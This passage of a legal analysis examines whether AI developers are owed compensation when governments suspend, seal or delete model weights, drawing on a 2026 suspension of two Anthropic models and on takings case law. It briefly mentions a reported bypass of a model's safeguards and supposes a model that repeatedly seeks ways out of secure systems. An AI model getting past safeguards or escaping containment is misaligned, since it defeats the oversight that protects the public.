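In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit confirmed that a claim for compensation can proceed even if the agency lacked authority for its order. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords from evicting many tenants who had stopped paying rent. The Supreme Court concluded in 2021 that the CDC had probably exceeded its powers. When landlords sued for compensation, the trial court dismissed their suit because the CDC had lacked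 authority. The Federal Circuit revived it because the officials had acted within the normal scope of their duties while trying in good faith to apply a statute, and Congress had not expressly forbidden what they did.

*Darby* removes an obstacle for AI developers, but they must still prove the rest of their claim. The landlords in *Darby* could argue that the government had forced them to let other people occupy their buildings, which courts treat much more strictly than a limit on sales. A developer under a suspension or withdrawal order keeps exclusive possession of its weights, so courts would normally apply the Penn Central test to its claim. *Darby* also does not cover officials who act wholly outside their role. If an agency with no power over software tried to ban an AI model, the developer could probably get the ban overturned but might receive nothing for the sales it lost in the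 meantime.

### The June 2026 suspension

The directive against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier AI model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig. Export controls can require a license to send a technology abroad, and they can treat giving a foreign national access to it inside the United States as an export. The Commerce Department used them to bar all foreign nationals from the two models, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

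The US government's letter ordering Anthropic to suspend access arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and the government gave its evidence only orally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

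That last step would complicate a claim for compensation, because the directive did not forbid sales to Americans and the government could say that Anthropic chose to stop them. Anthropic would answer that it had no other way to comply that evening. A statutory indemnity could settle this dispute by covering any loss from reasonable steps to comply.

Anthropic might have had no claim if it had withdrawn Fable before the government ordered it to. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked the company to withdraw the model voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. A developer that agrees to such a request will struggle to show that the government took anything. If compensation depends on a formal order, developers have a reason to refuse informal requests and wait for the order, even when the danger is real.

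The government treated the suspension as temporary from early on. According to InfoQ (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the government hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release. On June 26 the Commerce Department let the company restore access to Mythos 5 for what its letter called "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

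By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models, quick warnings about serious flaws, and staff and computing power for joint research. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Commerce Secretary's letter linked lifting the controls to the company's agreement to look for and address security risks. Keeping these promises also costs money, which a takings award would probably not cover.

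Anthropic is not publicly known to have claimed compensation. Its customer Legion sued the United States, and *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the case on June 24, while the models were still off. If Legion sought compensation, it would have to overcome the rule on collateral interests.

No figure for Anthropic's lost revenue has come to light either. Business Standard's report on the October prospectus describes the suspension but gives no figure for the loss. The company amended that filing in November to add third-quarter results, which showed revenue rising to $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But that quarter began on July 1, the day Fable 5 came back, so those results would not reflect sales lost in June.

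If Anthropic did sue, it would probably lose because the economic impact was small. The order lasted 18 days, and customers could still use the company's other models. Anthropic would have a stronger argument about its expectations, since no American developer had faced such an order before. It could also argue that the government had singled it out. Its tests found that several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. A judge could consider that evidence when asking how the government had spread the burden, but could not use it to decide whether the order was wise.

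A permanent ban would have made these arguments much more valuable, because Anthropic would have lost almost all the sales income from a model that had been on the market for three days. Anthropic has until June 2032, six years after the order, to file a takings claim. But it has good reasons not to sue, since it wants to sell shares to the public and has just promised to work more closely with the government.

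## Testing an order to delete the weights

Unlike a withdrawal, which lets the developer keep the file, a deletion order leaves it with nothing to sell, use or store. That difference may let the developer avoid the Penn Central test, because courts apply stricter rules when the government physically appropriates property or when a regulation destroys all of its economic use. In either case, judges generally order payment without weighing the owner's expectations against the public purpose. Judges disagree about how far these rules apply beyond land and physical goods. The developer also has to show that it had a property right in the weights.

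### What the developer owns

Trade secret law gives the developer its best claim. Justice Blackmun's 1984 opinion in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* used the standard definition of a trade secret, which is information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. Closely guarded weights fit that definition. A developer that has published its weights for anyone to download has no trade secret for a deletion order to take.

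Copyright and patents add little, because no human wrote the weights and, as Musser notes, an abstract description of an algorithm does not qualify for a patent. It is also unclear whether the Takings Clause protects patents. Musser cites a 2006 Federal Circuit decision that patent owners have no constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents.

The developer or its cloud host also owns the drives that store the copies. An order to shred the drives would destroy ordinary physical property, but erasing them would leave them usable, and an empty drive is worth almost nothing compared with the model. The drives matter mainly in court, because a judge who doubts that the government can seize information may accept that it can seize a particular copy on a particular drive.

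### What *Monsanto* decided

A company must submit safety data to register a pesticide with the EPA. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data. Congress allowed the EPA to use one company's data when judging a competitor's application and to show health and safety data to the public. Monsanto sued, and a trial judge blocked both practices.

The Supreme Court held that the government's liability depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed that the EPA would not disclose trade secrets or use them for a competitor without the owner's consent, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. From October 1978, the statute expressly allowed the EPA to disclose data and, after a period of exclusive use, to use it for competitors. Monsanto kept submitting data because it wanted the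 registrations, so it could not claim that disclosure or use under those terms was a taking.

Before October 1972, the pesticide statute did not say whether the government would keep companies' trade secrets confidential. Justice Blackmun held that a company in a closely regulated industry could not reasonably expect secrecy without an express promise, even though a general criminal law forbade officials to leak trade secrets. Justice O'Connor dissented on this point. She thought it strange that a company with good lawyers could rely on a promise of secrecy only if it appeared in the pesticide chapter of the federal code.

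AI developers in 2026 are in a similar position to Monsanto before 1972, since no federal statute guarantees that they may keep their weights or provides that they may have to delete them. They can argue that their industry, unlike the pesticide industry, has no long history of regulation. They also do not normally hand their weights to the government, so the date of submission is not a useful test. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, looks instead to the law in force when the company developed the information, which for weights would be the time of training.

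*Monsanto* also matters for the design of a claims procedure. A competitor that wanted to rely on Monsanto's data within 15 years of submission had to offer to pay for them. If they could not agree, either company could demand binding arbitration, and courts could review the result only for fraud or misrepresentation. A data owner that refused to take part forfeited its claim. Monsanto argued that this scheme was unconstitutional, but Blackmun declined to rule on that because no arbitration had happened yet. He concluded that Monsanto had to go through arbitration first and could then sue the government only if the result fell short of just compensation, and only for the difference. Since Monsanto could sue for money later, it could not stop the EPA in advance.

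In *Thomas v. Union Carbide*, the Court held, in an opinion by Justice O'Connor, that Congress may choose binding arbitration with so little court review. Musser recommends that AI laws include a similar procedure, partly because judges would then be less likely to strike down the whole law. Under the pesticide scheme, the competitor paid because it benefited from the data. But nobody receives deleted weights, so the money would have to come from the government or a fund that the law created.

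### How unsettled the law is

According to Musser, only one court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report each brand's additives in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The companies guarded their recipes closely and had tried without success to copy one another's. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, initially upheld the law, but on rehearing in 2002 it ruled for the companies by two votes to one.

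The two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. In *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly*, Judge Torruella (2002) applied the Penn Central factors and thought that the companies' expectations and the size of their loss might not be enough. The deciding factor for him was that the law would wipe out valuable secrets for a speculative gain in public health. Judge Selya thought *Monsanto* had already provided a simpler rule, that disclosure by the government is a taking if the owner reasonably expects secrecy. Torruella objected that this rule would cast doubt on many federal laws that let officials reveal chemical companies' secrets when health requires it.

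Torruella's reasoning is weaker today than it was in 2002. He relied heavily on his doubt that publishing the lists would improve anyone's health, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that judges may not consider a regulation's effectiveness when deciding whether it is a taking. Selya's rule does not depend on effectiveness, but no other judge joined his opinion.

The tobacco companies and Monsanto were also fighting disclosure, which would have let competitors use their secrets, whereas deleting a model's weights reveals nothing to competitors. The government could argue that a trade secret is a right to keep others out, and that a deletion order leaves this right intact. But Blackmun described property as including the rights to possess, use and dispose of a thing, and deletion ends all three. He also quoted an earlier decision that a taking depends on what the owner loses, whether or not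 the government gains anything.

### Physical appropriation and total loss

The leading case on the physical appropriation of goods concerned a federal program meant to stabilize the raisin market, which required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government without payment. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes personal property (movable goods), just as it does when it takes land, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Eight of the nine justices agreed that the program took the raisins. Only Justice Sotomayor thought the case belonged under the rules for regulations, Legal Planet's *Breaking News* (2015) reported.

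Like the raisin growers in *Horne*, a developer under a deletion order has to give up the property itself. But the government received the raisins, and it would receive nothing from a deletion. Weights are also information, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether information can be physically taken. In *Monsanto*, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Appellant* called comparisons between test data and invaded land "overdrawn". The Court decided that case on the company's expectations and did not discuss physical takings. Judge Torruella refused to read this silence as a ruling that intellectual property cannot be physically taken.

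The rule on total loss comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which a ban on coastal construction had made an owner's two beachfront lots worthless. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it denies an owner all economically beneficial use of land, unless the restriction only enforces a limit that was already part of the title, such as one imposed by nuisance law. The Court also warned owners of movable goods that new regulations might make their property worthless, because governments have traditionally had more control over commerce than over land. For this reason, Torruella would not simply apply the rule to trade secrets. The Federal Circuit has occasionally applied it to physical goods, but in 2014 it left open whether the rule covers intangible property.

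A loss of 95 percent is not enough under *Lucas*, so the developer's claim depends heavily on how the judge defines the property. If the property is the weights, deletion destroys all of it. If it is the whole body of secrets behind the model, the developer still has its data, code and know-how. Suppose these would let the invented developer train a similar model for $600 million, when the first one cost $1.0 billion. The government could then argue that $400 million of value had survived. It would lose this argument if it also banned retraining, so a ban would strengthen the developer's claim to payment, even though it may be necessary for safety.

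### The bump-stock cases

A long dispute over bump stocks is the best guide to how courts might treat a deletion order. These devices use a rifle's recoil to fire repeatedly while the shooter's finger stays still. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used them to kill 58 people and wound about 500. A 1986 statute bans private possession of machine guns, except those lawfully owned before it took effect. Until the shooting, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had told manufacturers in a series of letters that certain bump stocks were not machine guns.

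In December 2018 the ATF issued a rule that classified bump stocks as machine guns. Owners had until March 26, 2019, to destroy them or surrender them at an ATF office, and anyone who knowingly kept one faced prosecution. Several owners destroyed theirs and sued for compensation. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed their suits on police-power grounds.

The Federal Circuit upheld the dismissals in 2021 for a different reason. Judge Taranto (2021), in *McCutchen v. United States*, pointed out that the 1986 ban was older than any of the bump stocks covered by the rule, and that the owners accepted the ATF's rule as a valid reading of the ban. On that assumption, nobody had ever owned one of these bump stocks free of the duty to give it up, so the government took nothing by enforcing that duty. The ATF's earlier letters did not help the owners, because its public handbook warned that it could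 correct such letters. The trial judge had thought that an order to destroy goods is not a physical taking, but Taranto expressly left that question open.

In 2024, the Supreme Court rejected the assumption behind that decision. It held in *Garland v. Cargill*, a case brought by other owners, that bump stocks are not machine guns, and it struck down the rule. The 1986 ban had therefore never covered bump stocks, so it could not have limited anyone's title to them. The Court of Federal Claims reopened the compensation suit that September.

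The government now argued that it had seized nothing because it had only required owners to destroy their own devices. In May 2025 the court rejected this argument in a passage quoted by the property-law blog Inverse Condemnation. The court reasoned that the raisin growers had lost their property through a "formal demand" backed by penalties, and that the bump-stock rule made the same kind of demand. If higher courts accept this reasoning, the government will not be able to avoid paying for deleted weights on the ground that it never received them.

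The next ruling came on June 5, 2026, a week before the directive against Fable 5. It concerned Slide Fire, which says it was the only US manufacturer of bump stocks. Slide Fire says it had to destroy more than 85,000 of them, worth $350 to $1,200 each, so its claim for the devices alone could be about $30 million to $102 million. Most were in the warehouse of a dealer, who also claimed them, but the court had already found that the dealer was only holding them for sale and that Slide Fire still owned them. By the same reasoning, a cloud host that stores a developer's weights would have no claim to their value.

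In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, Senior Judge Smith (2026) allowed Slide Fire to seek compensation for the devices and for the cost of destroying them. The company said an ATF agent had refused to accept the devices and had supervised their destruction instead. Smith reasoned that every dollar Slide Fire spent on destroying them saved the government a dollar, so the cost could be an *illegal exaction*, meaning money the government obtained unlawfully. This theory works only because the rule was unlawful, so a developer that spends money erasing its weights under a valid order could not use it. An indemnity could cover that expense.

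Slide Fire also said the rule had made its ten patents, a trademark and a copyright "effectively useless". Smith held that patents are property under the Takings Clause and that the *Lucas* rule can apply to intangible property. The ban lasted only about five years, but he treated the loss as total and permanent because the ATF had intended the ban to be permanent.

This part of the ruling would help an AI developer most, but it is also the easiest to challenge. The ATF's rule did not mention patents. A patent lets its owner stop other people from making an invention, and the ban left that right in place. Smith answered that the rule had effectively canceled the patents, since the company could no longer make or sell what they covered. An appeals court might well see the company's loss as ordinary lost sales.

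The rulings of 2025 and 2026 only allowed claims to proceed. Smith assumed that Slide Fire's account was true, as judges must at this stage, and he awarded no money. The parties still have to gather evidence on how much value the patents lost. Other judges on the court do not have to follow his reasoning, and the Federal Circuit may reject it.

### Licensing models before training

*McCutchen* suggests that Congress could reduce the cost of future deletion orders by banning unlicensed possession of certain kinds of model before developers train them. A developer would then own any such model subject to that limit from the start. No American law imposed such a ban in 2026, so developers had a stronger basis for claiming compensation than the bump-stock owners did in 2021.

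Such a law would have to be specific. Taranto stressed that the 1986 ban defined machine guns by how they physically operate. He distinguished it from broad statutes that authorize an agency to regulate in the future, which the Federal Circuit has held do not limit an owner's title. A law letting officials act against "unsafe AI" would probably count as broad. A ban on keeping the weights of any model that passes a defined test of its ability to help make biological weapons would be much closer to the machine-gun ban. Agencies may not be able to stretch a specific ban to cover something new. In *Cargill*, the Supreme Court rejected an agency's attempt to apply the machine-gun ban to bump stocks. The Court also ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes in 2024, so regulators have less room to fill gaps.

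It is harder to be specific about AI than about guns, because nobody knows in advance which dangerous abilities a model will have. Congress could let the regulator add new tests, but a test added after training would look like a new law to the model's developer. A license should therefore state that officials may revoke it and order deletion if they later find that the model is dangerous. The ATF's handbook protected the government similarly by warning that the agency's letters were provisional.

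Existing models need separate treatment. Smith notes that when Congress banned machine guns in 1986, it exempted those already in lawful private hands, partly to avoid a large compensation bill. Exempting existing models would make little sense if they were dangerous, so Congress would have to pay for them or accept the risk of lawsuits. A California law requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, even for models released before it passed. Sokhansanj thinks this retroactive reach could strengthen the takings claim brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that such general summaries threatened any trade secret. The company appealed.

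The main legal objection to advance licensing is the doctrine of *unconstitutional conditions*, which bars the government from making people give up a constitutional right, such as the right to compensation, in exchange for a benefit that has little to do with the property. In *Monsanto* the Supreme Court let the government require a company to give up secrecy in exchange for a pesticide registration, because the condition was rationally related to a legitimate government interest. But Torruella thought that permission to sell a legal product, like permission to build on one's own land, was no special benefit. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Horne*, where it held that the government could not make growers surrender some of their raisins as a condition of selling the rest across state lines. It distinguished *Monsanto* partly on the ground that pesticides, unlike raisins, are dangerous.

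A model that can help someone build a weapon is more like a dangerous pesticide than a raisin. A licensing law is therefore safest from legal challenge if it applies only to models with defined dangerous abilities and requires deletion only because of those abilities. A law that made every developer of a large model waive compensation for any future order would be much easier to challenge.

*Palazzolo v. Rhode Island*, a 2001 Supreme Court decision, also limits how far advance notice can protect a government from takings claims. The Court held that buying land after a regulation takes effect does not automatically defeat the buyer's claim, since otherwise the state could put "an expiration date on the Takings Clause". But the land existed before the regulation, and an earlier owner had held it without that restriction. A model trained after a licensing law took effect would have been subject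 to its limits from the start, so *McCutchen* is the closer comparison, though no court has yet applied it to AI.

### Deletion and sealed storage compared

In the invented case, deletion on the first day destroys the model's full value of $1.7 billion, internal use included. Sealing the weights until the successor arrives 12 months later costs the developer just as much, but its legal position is different. If the value of internal use is also spread evenly over the year, the main possibilities look like this:

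| Order | Value lost | Developer's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion on the first day | $1.7 billion | Physical appropriation, or total loss under *Lucas* |
| Sealing for six months during an investigation | $850 million | Penn Central test |
| Sealing for 12 months | $1.7 billion | Total loss, though the order is temporary |
| Sealing for nine months, then deletion | $1.275 billion, then $425 million | Penn Central test for the sealing, stricter rules for the deletion |

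A short seal is the easiest to defend. Smith distinguished permanent bans from pauses that give officials time to make an informed decision, and courts judge such pauses under the *Penn Central* test. A 12-month seal is harder to classify because the file is worth almost nothing by the time the developer gets it back, yet the Federal Circuit has held that a temporary restriction cannot be a total taking under *Lucas*.

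Where the sealed file is kept could also decide which test the judge applies. If officials move the only copy to a government building, the developer can say that it had to surrender its property, much like the owners who could hand their bump stocks to the ATF. If the encrypted file stays on the developer's premises, the order looks more like a ban on using it. The developer would reply that a file it cannot open is useless wherever it is kept. Even so, officials should not move the file unless security requires it.

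The last row of the table shows how a government could use a seal to save money. Just compensation usually depends on the property's value when the government takes it, and after nine months the model has only $425 million of value left. Officials who expect to order deletion could therefore seal the weights first, wait, and delete them once they are worth little. The developer would argue that the seal and the deletion were one taking that began on the first day, but that argument might not persuade a judge if the investigation was genuine. A compensation statute could remove this incentive by requiring officials who delete a sealed model to pay its value on the day they sealed it.

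## When danger excuses the government from paying

When a developer claims payment for a withdrawn or deleted model, the government will usually reply that it owes nothing because the model was dangerous. That reply can rest on three legal defenses, which lawyers often confuse. *Nuisance* means the owner never had a right to the harmful use, so a ban on it takes nothing. The *police power* lets a legislature ban or condemn harmful goods without paying, even if people owned them lawfully until then. *Necessity* lets officials destroy property, even harmless property, to stop an imminent disaster. Each defense depends on different facts, so the government may succeed with one and fail with another.

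### Nuisance

A nuisance is a use of property that unreasonably harms the neighbors or the public, such as a factory that poisons a river. The nuisance defense matters most for deletion, because *Lucas* made it the main way for a government to avoid paying for a total loss. The Supreme Court gave the example of a nuclear power plant that turns out to stand on an earthquake fault. Officials could order the plant removed without compensating its owner, even if the land had no other profitable use. A model that turns out to have a dangerous ability its developer didn't expect is in a similar position.

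The government has to show that nuisance law already forbade the use, and passing a statute that calls the use harmful is not enough. Under *Lucas*, judges consider how serious the harm is, how valuable the activity is to society, and how easily either side could prevent the harm. A developer could point to its model's many harmless uses and to filters that block the harmful ones. It could also point to competitors, because *Lucas* treats others being allowed to continue the same use as a sign that no nuisance rule forbids it. This argument would have weakened the government's defense of a permanent ban on Fable 5, since Anthropic found that rival models could identify the same software flaws. However, new knowledge can turn an accepted use into a nuisance.

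Another difficulty is that customers often do the actual harm. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to hold Johnson & Johnson liable in nuisance for harm from opioids, partly because a manufacturer does not control its product after selling it. This reasoning would give more protection to an AI developer that had published its model's weights than to one that keeps control by running its model for customers over the internet.

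### Police power

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas in 1877, when brewing was legal there. The state then banned making alcohol for drinking, which cut the brewery's value from $10,000 to at most $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him no compensation, because banning a use that the legislature has validly found harmful to health, morals or safety is not a taking for public use.

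*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) went further, because the state ordered an owner to destroy property. Red cedars in Virginia carried a fungus that did them little harm but ruined nearby apple orchards. A state official ordered Miller to cut down his ornamental cedars. He received $100 for felling them and could keep the wood, but got nothing for the drop in his land's value. The Supreme Court upheld the order without deciding whether the trees were a nuisance. It reasoned that Virginia had to choose between two kinds of property and could prefer the more valuable one.

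A deletion order resembles the order to fell the cedars, and the danger to people might be much greater. But *Lucas* later limited how far governments can rely on these older cases. The Court observed that officials can describe almost any regulation as preventing harm, so that description alone cannot excuse the government from paying for a total loss. The police-power defense is therefore strong against a claim over a withdrawal, because the developer keeps some use of its model. Its strength against a claim over deletion depends on whether judges apply *Lucas* to model weights at all.

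The Federal Circuit ruled more favorably for the government in *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008). Federal investigators had seized prescription drugs belonging to AmeriSource, a wholesaler, as evidence against a pharmacy. AmeriSource had done nothing wrong, and the drugs expired while the government held them. The court refused compensation because the government had seized the drugs to enforce criminal law, which the court did not consider a "public use". A sealed model would lose its value in much the same way. But a regulator that seals a model because of its capabilities is not collecting evidence of a crime, and the Federal Circuit did not treat safety as a complete defense in *Rose Acre*.

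### Necessity

The classic example of necessity is destroying a building to stop a fire from spreading. In *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879), the Supreme Court refused compensation to an owner whose building firefighters had destroyed for this reason. Massachusetts had an early indemnity statute that offered payment in such cases, but the owner lost because the statute required at least three fire engineers to order the destruction jointly, and they had not done so.

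*United States v. Caltex* (1952) applied the same idea to war. In December 1941 the US Army demolished oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The government paid the oil companies for fuel and vehicles, and the Supreme Court held that it did not have to pay for the terminals.

In both cases the owner would probably have lost the property anyway. In *Baker v. City of McKinney*, Justice Sotomayor (2024) distinguished such *inevitable* destruction from destruction that is only *necessary*. Texas police had wrecked a woman's house to reach an armed kidnapper. They had to act, but nothing else was about to destroy the house. Sotomayor called it an open question whether the government may refuse to pay in such a case.

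The loss of an AI model might be inevitable if intruders were already copying its weights when officials ordered the developer to erase the exposed copy, which would be close to *Caltex*. A model in a secure data center is different because it would have kept earning money without the order.

Necessity also lasts only as long as the emergency. Once officials have sealed a model, they usually have time to test it, consult experts and hear the developer. Suppose they seal the invented developer's model on the first day and confirm the danger 14 days later. Necessity could excuse the government from paying for the loss in those two weeks, about $65 million of the model's $1.7 billion value. If the government then deleted the model, it would normally have to rely on nuisance or the police power to avoid paying for the rest, unless it could show that even a sealed copy was about to escape.

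### *Pena v. City of Los Angeles*

The most important recent decision on necessity is *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (Bennett and Friedland, 2025), which arose from a police standoff at a Los Angeles print shop. On August 3, 2022, an armed fugitive threw the owner, Carlos Pena, out of the front door and barricaded himself inside. The standoff lasted 13 hours, and police fired dozens of tear gas canisters through the walls, door, roof and windows. When they went in, the fugitive had escaped.

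Pena estimated the damage at more than $60,000. The libertarian magazine Reason reported that his insurer refused to pay, which is common because many policies exclude damage by the government. The US Marshals Service, whose deputies had been at the scene, told him to ask the Los Angeles police, and the city did not answer his claims. He sued under the Takings Clause. He accepted that the police had acted reasonably but did not think he alone should bear the cost.

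The trial judge ruled for the city because its officers had validly used the police power. On November 4, 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the result on a narrower ground. Judge Bennett left open whether a general police-power exception exists and held only that no taking occurs when officers destroy property while "acting reasonably in the necessary defense of public safety".

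Bennett relied mainly on history. He found no example from the founding era of a government having to pay for necessary destruction of this kind. In a 1788 case, Pennsylvania's highest court refused compensation for flour seized to keep it from the enemy during the Revolutionary War. He admitted that cases about fires were less consistent. Georgia's highest court said in 1849 that owners should be paid when the authorities destroy their property to stop a fire, but courts in other states disagreed. He also worried that police officers would have to consider the cost of compensation when making split-second decisions.

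Judge Friedland agreed that Pena should lose but rejected this reasoning. She pointed out that the flour case and *Caltex* both arose in wartime, and she thought the government should have to prove that an old limit on property rights applied. She found one in the long-standing privilege of police to enter property to make an arrest. An AI regulator could not rely on that privilege, because deleting a model does not help anyone make an arrest.

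Bennett's rule also fits a deletion order poorly. It covers law enforcement officers, and Pena had conceded that the destruction was necessary, which a developer is unlikely to do. An AI regulator may also have weeks to decide. Bennett quoted the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel to support his rule, but acknowledged that Vattel favored compensation for damage done "deliberately and by way of precaution", which fairly describes deleting a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

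### The split among appeals courts and the Supreme Court's refusal

The federal appeals courts disagree about whether the police power excuses payment in general:

| Appeals court | General police-power exception? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Third and Tenth Circuits | Yes, in unpublished decisions | Police damaged a house while pursuing a suspect (Tenth) |
| Fourth Circuit | No | A county's mosquito spray killed bees; no payment, because the harm was neither intended nor foreseeable |
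| Fifth Circuit | No, but it accepts a necessity exception | *Baker* |
| Sixth Circuit | No, but police have a privilege to make arrests | Police fired tear gas into the home of a murder suspect's parents |
| Seventh Circuit | Yes | Police damaged a landlord's property while investigating a tenant |
| Ninth Circuit | Undecided, but it accepts a necessity exception | *Pena* |
| Federal Circuit | Its decisions point both ways | *AmeriSource*; seized computer parts |

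The owner lost in all of these cases, so the judges disagree more about the reason than the result. The Federal Circuit's position is especially unclear. Sotomayor cited the court's *AmeriSource* decision as support for a general exception, while Bennett cited *Acadia Technology*, the court's 2006 decision on computer parts, as a rejection of one. In *Acadia* the court denied payment but wrote that the government cannot escape the Takings Clause simply by invoking the police power.

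Pena asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement, but the Court refused without comment on October 19, 2026 (Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026). According to the law professor Eugene Volokh in Reason's *The Occasional Left-Right Sotomayor-Gorsuch Alliance on Liberty-Related Cert. Opinions* (2026), the Court receives several thousand such requests a year, accepts fewer than 1 percent, and needs the votes of four of its nine justices to accept one.

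The Court's refusal to hear the case ended Pena's federal claim and left the Ninth Circuit's rule in force in the western states, including California, where many AI companies have their headquarters. It did not make that rule national law or approve Bennett's reasoning. When the Court declined to hear *Baker* in 2024, Sotomayor wrote that the denial "expresses no view on the merits". *Pena* would matter most if California or one of its cities ordered a model withdrawn or deleted, and it does not bind the Court of Federal Claims.

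On the same day, the Supreme Court also declined to hear a case about Chicago, which seizes and sells the cars of drivers with unpaid parking tickets. Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, agreed with that decision but wrote that she had "serious concerns" about the lower court's police-power reasoning. Reason's *Gorsuch and Sotomayor unite in another civil liberties case* (2026) quotes her suggestion that invoking law enforcement may not excuse a government from paying when it takes property for its own use. An intelligence agency that banned a model as too dangerous and then used it for its own hacking would face the same objection.

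### The argument for sharing the burden

The main principle favoring owners comes from *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). Suppliers had delivered materials to a company building boats for the Navy, and state law gave them a claim on the unfinished hulls until they were paid. When the builder defaulted, the government took the hulls, which made those claims worthless. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, explaining that the Takings Clause exists to stop the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens".

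Pena fits this principle better than an AI developer does, because he had nothing to do with the danger. The developer created the dangerous product and hoped to profit from it, and companies normally bear the cost of making their products safe. Customers that built a business on the model resemble Pena more closely, but the rule on collateral interests would probably defeat their claims before a judge considered fairness.

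Friedland thought that *Armstrong* did not help even Pena, because the fugitive, not the government, had chosen the shop. But an AI regulator chooses which models to order withdrawn. If five companies sell models with the same dangerous ability and the regulator orders only one company to withdraw its model, that company has a good argument that it is paying for everyone's safety. The argument is stronger if the regulator chose that company because it had tested its model more carefully than the others and reported what it found.

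### Four levels of proof

No court has yet applied these defenses to an order against an AI model. The table gives a rough estimate of their strength.

| What the government can prove | Nuisance | Police power | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has already done serious harm | Strong if the harm is likely to recur | Strong | Strong while the harm continues |
| The model can cause mass harm | Fairly strong | Strong for withdrawal, uncertain for deletion | Strong for urgent suspension, weak for deletion if sealing would work |
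| One test suggests danger, but experts dispute it | Weak | Fair for a short suspension | Fair for a short suspension |
| Future models may be dangerous | Very weak | Weak, except for limited restrictions on sales | Very weak |

Even after real harm, the government has to show that the model caused it. If a badly secured test was the main cause of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, better security might remove the danger, and the developer could keep the weights. The case for acting against the model itself is much stronger if the model repeatedly looks for ways out of secure systems.

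The hardest case for a compensation rule is a model that has been shown to be capable of causing mass harm. A good experiment might ask some volunteers without scientific training to plan a biological attack with the model's help, and others to plan one with only an ordinary search engine. Experts would judge the plans without knowing which group had written them. If the group using the model did much better, that would support comparing the model to the power plant on the fault line, and the government might owe nothing even though the developer had broken no rule. The proof could also come from the developer's own test, as in the invented case, so the government's defense would be strongest against the developers that tested most thoroughly for danger.

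When experts dispute a test result, it matters who pays for an honest mistake. In 2022, police in South Bend, Indiana, fired 30 tear gas canisters into Amy Hadley's home because they wrongly believed that a fugitive, who had never been in the house, had used the internet there. She put the damage at $16,000 or more, but the Seventh Circuit denied her claim under its general exception, Reason reported. By the same reasoning, a government could owe nothing for suspending a model that turned out to be harmless. A court that required necessity would ask whether officials had good grounds for their belief. Those grounds weaken if officials let weeks pass without repeating the test.

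General fear of future models is a weak reason for the government not to pay. A company stopped before training may still lose its claim, but only because it does not yet own any weights. If the government orders a working model withdrawn to slow the whole industry, the public gains time at one company's expense. That is close to what *Armstrong* forbids, though a court might still deny payment if the company's loss was small.

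### What officials should record before acting

Officials should put their reasons in writing before they issue an order, or within a few days afterward if the danger is urgent. A letter without details, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, would be little help in court.

The agency's record should describe what the model did, how often, with which safeguards switched on, and whether anyone outside the agency reproduced the result. It should also compare the model with rival models and with information that is already public, because a danger that would exist without the model is a poor reason to single out one company. To support a nuisance defense, officials should identify the existing legal rule that the dangerous use would violate and explain why the harmless uses cannot continue without it.

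To show that an order is necessary, officials should state how soon they expect harm and why a less restrictive order would not prevent it. If they order a model deleted, they should explain specifically why sealing it is not enough. They should also record whether any government agency intends to use the model. They can put any secret evidence in a separate file for the judge.

Before the developer deletes any weights, an independent expert should repeat the decisive tests and keep the model's full answers as evidence for the government's defense. If the answers are themselves dangerous, the expert should store them securely.

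## The law in Europe and under investment treaties

A developer that loses a model to a European order cannot rely on the Takings Clause, but European judges also protect property. They mostly ask whether the state treated the owner fairly overall, and payment is only one factor they consider.

### Deprivation and control of use

The two most important texts are Article 17 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 17 applies to the EU's own institutions and to national governments carrying out EU law, so it would govern a withdrawal under Article 93 of the AI Act. Article 1 of Protocol 1 binds 44 countries, including the United Kingdom.

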